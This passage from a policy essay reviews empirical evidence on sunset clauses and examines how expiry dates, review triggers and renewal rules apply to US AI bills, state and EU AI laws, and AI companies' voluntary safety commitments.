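To get around this, Fagan and Bilgel needed something that affects whether a legislator chooses a temporary law but doesn't otherwise affect whether the bill passes. They used the legislator's number of children, presumably because parents may care more about leaving lasting laws behind. They estimated two equations together, one predicting whether a bill has a sunset clause and the other predicting whether it passes, and allowed the unobserved influences on the two outcomes to be related.

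Underhill and Ayres estimate that including a sunset clause raises a bill's chance of passage by 60 per cent on average. This is almost certainly a relative increase rather than 60 percentage points, since only about one in eight time-limited bills passed. A 60 per cent increase would raise the passage rate of permanent bills from 5 to 8 per cent, so differences between the bills would account for more than half of the raw gap between permanent and time-limited bills. For bills that already include a sunset clause, the estimated increase is about 20 per cent. Underhill and Ayres interpret this as the effect of adding another time limit, but it could instead be the effect of a clause on bills whose sponsors chose to include one. In that case, it would be the better guide to practice.

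The result supports Gersen's theory that temporary laws take less effort to enact, provided that the sponsor's number of children is a valid instrument. It may not be, because family size can vary with a sponsor's age, religion and party, and party affected a bill's prospects in a Congress that Democrats controlled.

Underhill and Ayres ran an experiment to find out whose support for a law changes when it has an expiry date. In autumn 2019 they recruited 1,639 US adults through an online marketplace for small tasks and asked each to read about one proposed law. They randomly varied the topic (drug overdoses or Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes), the political slant (liberal, neutral or conservative) and the expiry provision. For example, the liberal drug law allowed supervised places to take drugs, while the conservative one increased penalties for possession. Some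 laws had no expiry date, some expired after five years unless Congress renewed them (a standard sunset), and some expired after five years unless the health department certified that they had worked (a conditional sunset).

Neither kind of sunset clause changed overall support. The average effect on a seven-point scale was almost exactly zero for the standard clause and 0.06 for the conditional one, well within what chance could produce. Differences appeared when Underhill and Ayres separated readers by their politics.

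| Average support, from 1 to 7 | No expiry date | Standard sunset | Conditional sunset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals reading conservative laws | 2.70 | 3.25 | 3.33 |
| Conservatives reading liberal laws | 3.92 | 3.74 | 3.84 |
| Liberals reading liberal laws | 5.24 | 4.92 | 5.19 |
| Conservatives reading conservative laws | 4.48 | 4.88 | 5.08 |

Both clauses made liberals significantly more willing to accept conservative laws, although on average they still opposed them. Conservatives showed no similar shift toward liberal laws. Underhill and Ayres call this a "sucker" effect and suggest that frequent use of sunset clauses could move legislation to the right over time. They had not predicted the asymmetry, and the explanations they later tested didn't account for it. One clue is that conservatives thought Congress was more likely to keep a law with a sunset clause even if research showed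 it didn't work. Congress's repeated extensions of the PATRIOT Act without changes gave them some reason to think so.

Underhill and Ayres had expected the conditional sunset to win more support than the standard one, because it ties the law's survival to evidence. But support did not differ significantly between the two. Of the two, only the standard clause made people more confident that the law would work. One possible reason is that all the laws in the experiment included funding for research, even those without an expiry date, so readers may already have expected an evaluation.

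The design of a conditional sunset would matter more in a legislature than in the experiment. A favourable evaluation may keep the law in force automatically, as it did there, or only allow legislators to renew it. In the second design, a law can be evaluated favourably and still lapse because legislators are deadlocked.

The results may not predict votes in Congress. The participants had nothing at stake, while legislators bargain with the same opponents for years and know how earlier sunsets turned out. Only about sixty conservatives read a liberal law under each expiry provision, so the experiment could have missed a modest shift among them. Underhill and Ayres also made many comparisons without correcting for how many they made. On both topics, liberals were more likely than conservatives to consider the goals a priority.

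An experiment in Israel bears more directly on renewal. Motsenok, Steiner and colleagues (2020), in *The slippery slope of rights-restricting temporary measures*, asked 1,206 people whether the security service should be allowed to use physical force in interrogating terrorism suspects. Some read that the policy was new, others that it had been in force for up to five years. None were told whether it had worked, yet people were more willing to extend an existing policy than to approve a new one. They may have reasoned that a policy still in force had not gone badly wrong. Even so, this preference makes renewal without review more likely.

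### The missing outcome

The state studies generally found that few agencies close after the first rounds of review. Where they found an effect on surviving agencies, it came through amendments and political leverage. Their findings on the benefits differ. Waller found no clear saving in state budgets, Sobel and Dove found less regulation, and Jones and Quandt found an increase in income far too large for budget savings or less regulation to explain.

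Fagan and Bilgel could be right that sunset clauses help bills pass Congress even though Underhill and Ayres found no rise in average support, because a sponsor needs to win over only a few opponents. The experiment suggests that the clauses would mainly help conservative bills. Fagan and Bilgel's results can't show whether this is true, because they did not separate bills by the party opposing them.

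In *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation, and Experimentalist Governance*, Bar-Siman-Tov (2017) reports that most of the temporary laws he studied from Israel's parliament expired, which also challenges the common belief that such laws nearly always become permanent. But he found a wide gap between how the parliament used temporary laws and the theory that they improve regulation. A high expiry rate can mean that temporary problems ended on schedule, that lawmakers judged the laws unnecessary, or that they never decided whether to renew them.

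None of these studies measures how often an expiry date leads to a real review. They measure closure rates, GDP and votes, so they don't provide the probabilities used in the worked example, which are the chances of a real review with and without a deadline and the chance that a rule lapses through deadlock. To estimate these, researchers would have to compare a large set of expiring rules with similar permanent ones, recording what evidence lawmakers gathered on each rule and whether it affected their decision. In *The Case for Contingent Regulatory Sunsets*, Manns (2025) proposes a pilot study that would be a step toward this. It would test whether inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal agencies, can usefully check major rules against their actual costs and benefits.

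## Expiry dates in AI laws, bills and company commitments

Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, argues that AI laws should expire unless legislators renew them. His *Avoiding Policy Malpractice in the Age of AI* uses a two-year term as its example. His *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI* lists what a legislature would have to decide in advance: the length of the trial period, the criteria for judging the law, the majority needed to extend it, and whether an extended law becomes permanent or faces another review. Frazier leaves these choices open. If renewal required a two-thirds majority rather than a simple one, more laws would lapse, including some that had worked.

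Frazier admits that sunset reviews often fall short in practice. Legislators may win over opponents by promising a faithful review, and the eventual evaluation may leave out something critical. He wants university centres for AI law to develop criteria and act as independent evaluators. He also suggests running a law as an experiment, with some AI companies following one set of testing steps and others another. That would give legislators better evidence than most sunset reviews have had. But only a few companies build the most advanced models, and the worst harms are rare, so a difference between two small groups would be hard to interpret.

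Dickinson and Frazier (2025) say in *How Not to Embarrass the Future* that a law with an expiry date "must earn renewal with evidence". They would also add a "sunrise clause", which delays a law's start until the responsible agency can enforce it. But they doubt that American legislators will do any of this, because elections reward visible action over patient study. They would rather let courts handle most AI harms under existing law on negligence, defective products and defamation.

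Dickinson and Frazier's enthusiasm for expiry dates depends on courts being able to deal with the harm after an AI statute lapses. But courts mostly act after somebody has been hurt, so they are better suited to handling defamation by a chatbot than a catastrophe. Dickinson and Frazier do accept temporary statutes for truly novel, systemic risks.

### The Great American AI Act

In June 2026, House members Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* for comment. The bill would put a three-year limit on four of its main parts.

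| Part of the draft | What it would do | Effect of expiry |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Stop states from specifically regulating the development of AI models | States regain that power |
| Transparency | Make developers publish safety information and report serious incidents | Developers no longer have to |
| Audits | Make the largest developers hire licensed outside auditors | Developers no longer have to |
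| Testing centre | Evaluate models and license the auditors | The centre closes |

The same expiry date would therefore help developers by ending their federal duties and help states by ending the preemption of their laws. If Congress deadlocked, developers would not necessarily escape all regulation, because states could presumably enforce those laws again. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the preemption could cover the laws on advanced AI in California, New York and Illinois.

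The audits and the preemption of state laws would expire on the same day, so both sides would have something to lose. An AI company that dislikes audits could not simply wait for them to expire, because it would also lose its protection from state laws. But the draft gives each part its own expiry clause, so Congress could extend preemption and let the audits lapse. The Internet Tax Freedom Act, a three-year preemption that Congress eventually made permanent, suggests this is a realistic danger.

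The draft's whistleblower protection has no expiry date, but it covers only reports of violations of federal law. Employees would have far fewer violations to report once the transparency and audit duties lapsed.

A review after three years would also have little evidence to work with. The Commerce Department would have 60 days to set up the testing centre and another three months to appoint its director, who would then have to write licensing rules for auditors. Audits would start within a year of enactment, which leaves about two years of audits before the deadline. From January 2028, the director would send Congress yearly recommendations on gaps in the law. If Congress had passed the draft in June 2026, it would have received two sets of recommendations before the deadline in June 2029.

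The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, approved of much of the draft but objected that most of its governance structure would wind down after three years, leaving it exposed to "volatile political winds". Anyone who wants Congress to reconsider the rules will see that exposure as the purpose of the clause. The objection is stronger for the institutions than for the rules, because a firm deciding whether to hire experts in model testing could count on only about two years of demand, and the centre would have to recruit scientists for an organisation that might soon close. A short term could therefore weaken the audits and the evidence they produce.

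The sponsors may have wanted the expiry date more to make preemption acceptable than to prompt a review. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Obernolte's office mentions an expiry date only for the preemption section, although the other three parts would end at the same time.

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, with no federal safety rules in their place. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The 2026 draft cut the term to three years and added federal duties, but the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan had already faced significant pushback over preemption.

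### The bill that followed

The sponsors answered the criticism by narrowing the preemption, but they also removed its expiry date. The *FRONTIER Act* (Obernolte, 2026), which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting and disclosure about catastrophic risks. The bill's federal duties would not expire either.

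Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, objected that this would permanently restrict states. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* adds that preemption would start immediately, while the market for independent assessors would take years to set up. The Act's text supports that complaint, because it has something like a sunrise clause for the assessments but none for preemption. Developers would need a compliance audit within about a year, but the deeper assessment of whether their safeguards are adequate would begin only a year after the government had licensed an assessor with room for a client.

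The FRONTIER Act uses expiry dates for emergency orders. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last at most 45 days and a final order at most 90. To renew a final order, the Secretary would have to make a new written finding based on the facts at that time, and the developer could challenge it in court.

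That is much closer to a guaranteed review than the three-year clauses were. The Secretary alone decides, so two chambers cannot deadlock, and a renewal without evidence would be open to legal challenge. The Secretary could still let an order lapse by doing nothing, perhaps under pressure from the company, without having to justify that choice in a written finding.

The bill would require officials to reconsider, at least every two years, the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending that determine which companies it covers. They could raise the thresholds but not lower them. A review could therefore release companies from the law, but Congress would have to act to extend it to smaller models if they turned out to be dangerous.

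LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that no AI bill approved in committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September. If Congress does not pass the FRONTIER Act before new members take their seats in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

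### State and European laws

Utah has already renewed a temporary AI law. Its Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024 required businesses to tell customers, if asked, that they were dealing with generative AI, and set up a state office to study the technology. The Act was due to expire on 1 May 2025. That spring legislators moved the date to July 2027 and, in a separate bill, narrowed the disclosure duties. Doctors and other professionals, for example, would have to volunteer the information only in high-risk interactions. Legislators clearly reconsidered the text, but the law had been in force for less than a year, so they can't have had much evidence about its effects.

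A California law barred police from using facial recognition with body cameras from January 2020 until it expired on 1 January 2023. Police groups opposed a bill to make the ban permanent, which failed in the state Senate in 2022. Because the ban was temporary, they only had to block its renewal. Few if any California forces were using facial recognition with body cameras when the ban began, so three years without it revealed little about the technology's harms or benefits.

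The main laws on advanced AI require periodic reviews or reports but have no general expiry date. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the state's technology department to recommend updates to the law's key definitions every year from 2027. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires annual reports from a new state office. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission must consider every year whether to change the lists of banned and high-risk uses. It must also evaluate the whole law by August 2029 and every four years after that.

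The EU's AI Act lets the Commission amend some of its details for five years, but this power renews automatically unless the European Parliament or the Council of member states objects. This reverses the usual sunset clause, because opponents have to act to end the power.

Review clauses have a mixed record. Frazier notes that nine US agencies examined more than 1,300 regulations between 2001 and 2006 and changed very little. A study of several hundred later reviews, completed by 2014, found that agencies revised, clarified or removed text 90 per cent of the time. That figure probably overstates how much the reviews achieved, since a clarification may be trivial. Still, the contrast suggests that results depend heavily on whether the government of the day wants to find anything to change.

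### How much AI changes before a deadline

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress by "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), it reports that time horizons on its mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, models would change a great deal even during a short statutory term.

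| Term | Example | Doublings | Increase in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | Final emergency order in the FRONTIER Act | 0.8 | Nearly twofold |
| 1 year | Utah's first term | 3.3 | 10-fold |
| 2 years | Frazier's example | 6.7 | 100-fold |
| 3 years | Great American AI Act draft | 10 | 1,000-fold |
| 4 years | The EU's cycle of full evaluations | 13.3 | 10,000-fold |

The longer rows extend the current pace arithmetically and are not forecasts. Public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours, and a thousand times that would be about thirteen years of full-time work. But even at half the current pace, horizons would still grow 32-fold in three years.

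A duty to report an incident within fifteen days makes sense however capable models become, but a threshold based on computing power may become outdated. Both federal bills define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and Dickinson and Frazier warn that such limits soon catch many more models than legislators intended. Better training methods may also produce dangerous models that fall below the threshold.

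Shorter terms increase the risk that a law will lapse through deadlock. If each deadline carries a 10 per cent chance of this, a law with a three-year term faces two deadlines in six years and has a 19 per cent chance of lapsing at least once. With a one-year term, it faces six deadlines and the chance rises to 47 per cent. Faster progress also increases the potential harm from a lapse, because a safety rule might expire just as models become able to do the kind of irreversible damage that made the sunset clause much less attractive in the worked example.

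A legislature could instead tie the review to AI capabilities. Both federal bills do this for company safeguards. If a model shows new abilities that invalidate an earlier assessment, the outside assessor has seven days to report it. Neither bill requires a review of the law itself when this happens.

With a capability trigger, a review would not have to wait three years when the relevant change came in six months. But someone has to decide when a model has crossed the threshold, and METR's difficulty in measuring current models shows how easily that decision could be disputed. The developer will usually know first and may prefer that the decision come late. A fixed date is crude but hard to dispute. A law can use both, so that the date guarantees a review if the measurements fail and the trigger brings the review forward if capabilities advance quickly. The trigger should start a review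 without ending the rule, since otherwise the law would be most likely to lapse just after a jump in capability.

### Promises made by companies

Much of AI safety policy still depends on promises that companies make and can revise. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to voluntary commitments with the White House, such as testing models before release. The companies stated that they intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. The commitments therefore have no fixed end date, and no official has the job of deciding when that condition has been met. SB 53 covers some of the same issues, for example, so a company could argue that its promise has partly ended.

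Companies have changed their safety frameworks without any deadline for doing so. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. New evaluations were due after a fourfold increase in effective computing power or after three months, combining a capability trigger with a time limit. In October 2024 Anthropic extended the three months to six. In February 2026 it dropped the promise to pause unilaterally, arguing that stopping alone made little sense while competitors continued, and introduced regular public reports on risk.

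In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, that allows it to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must say publicly that it is doing so and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. The clause resembles a conditional sunset, except that OpenAI itself decides whether the conditions have been met.

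In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company would wait a fixed 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. He described the policy as an experiment. At METR's rate, time horizons grow by about 9 per cent in that period. The wait gives staff a chance to find problems before the model helps to build its successor. Whether it produces a real review depends on what they test and whether a bad result would extend the wait.

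A company decides whether to renew its own commitments and is freed from any it lets expire, whereas the legislators who decide whether to renew a statute are usually not the people it binds. The company doesn't need two chambers to agree, but no outsider can require it to renew. Competitors, customers and employees can put pressure on the company if they notice the change.

An expiry date makes a statute less durable, but it might make a company's promise more durable if the company agrees not to withdraw the promise before then. Companies can usually withdraw undated promises whenever they like.

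Frazier and Dickinson argue for sunset clauses in statutes and do not extend the argument to company promises. Neither federal bill would put an expiry date on a company's safety framework, but both would require large developers to review their frameworks every year and publish a justification within 30 days of any significant change. SB 53 has a similar 30-day rule. Under all three, a company could still weaken its promises, but it would have to explain why.
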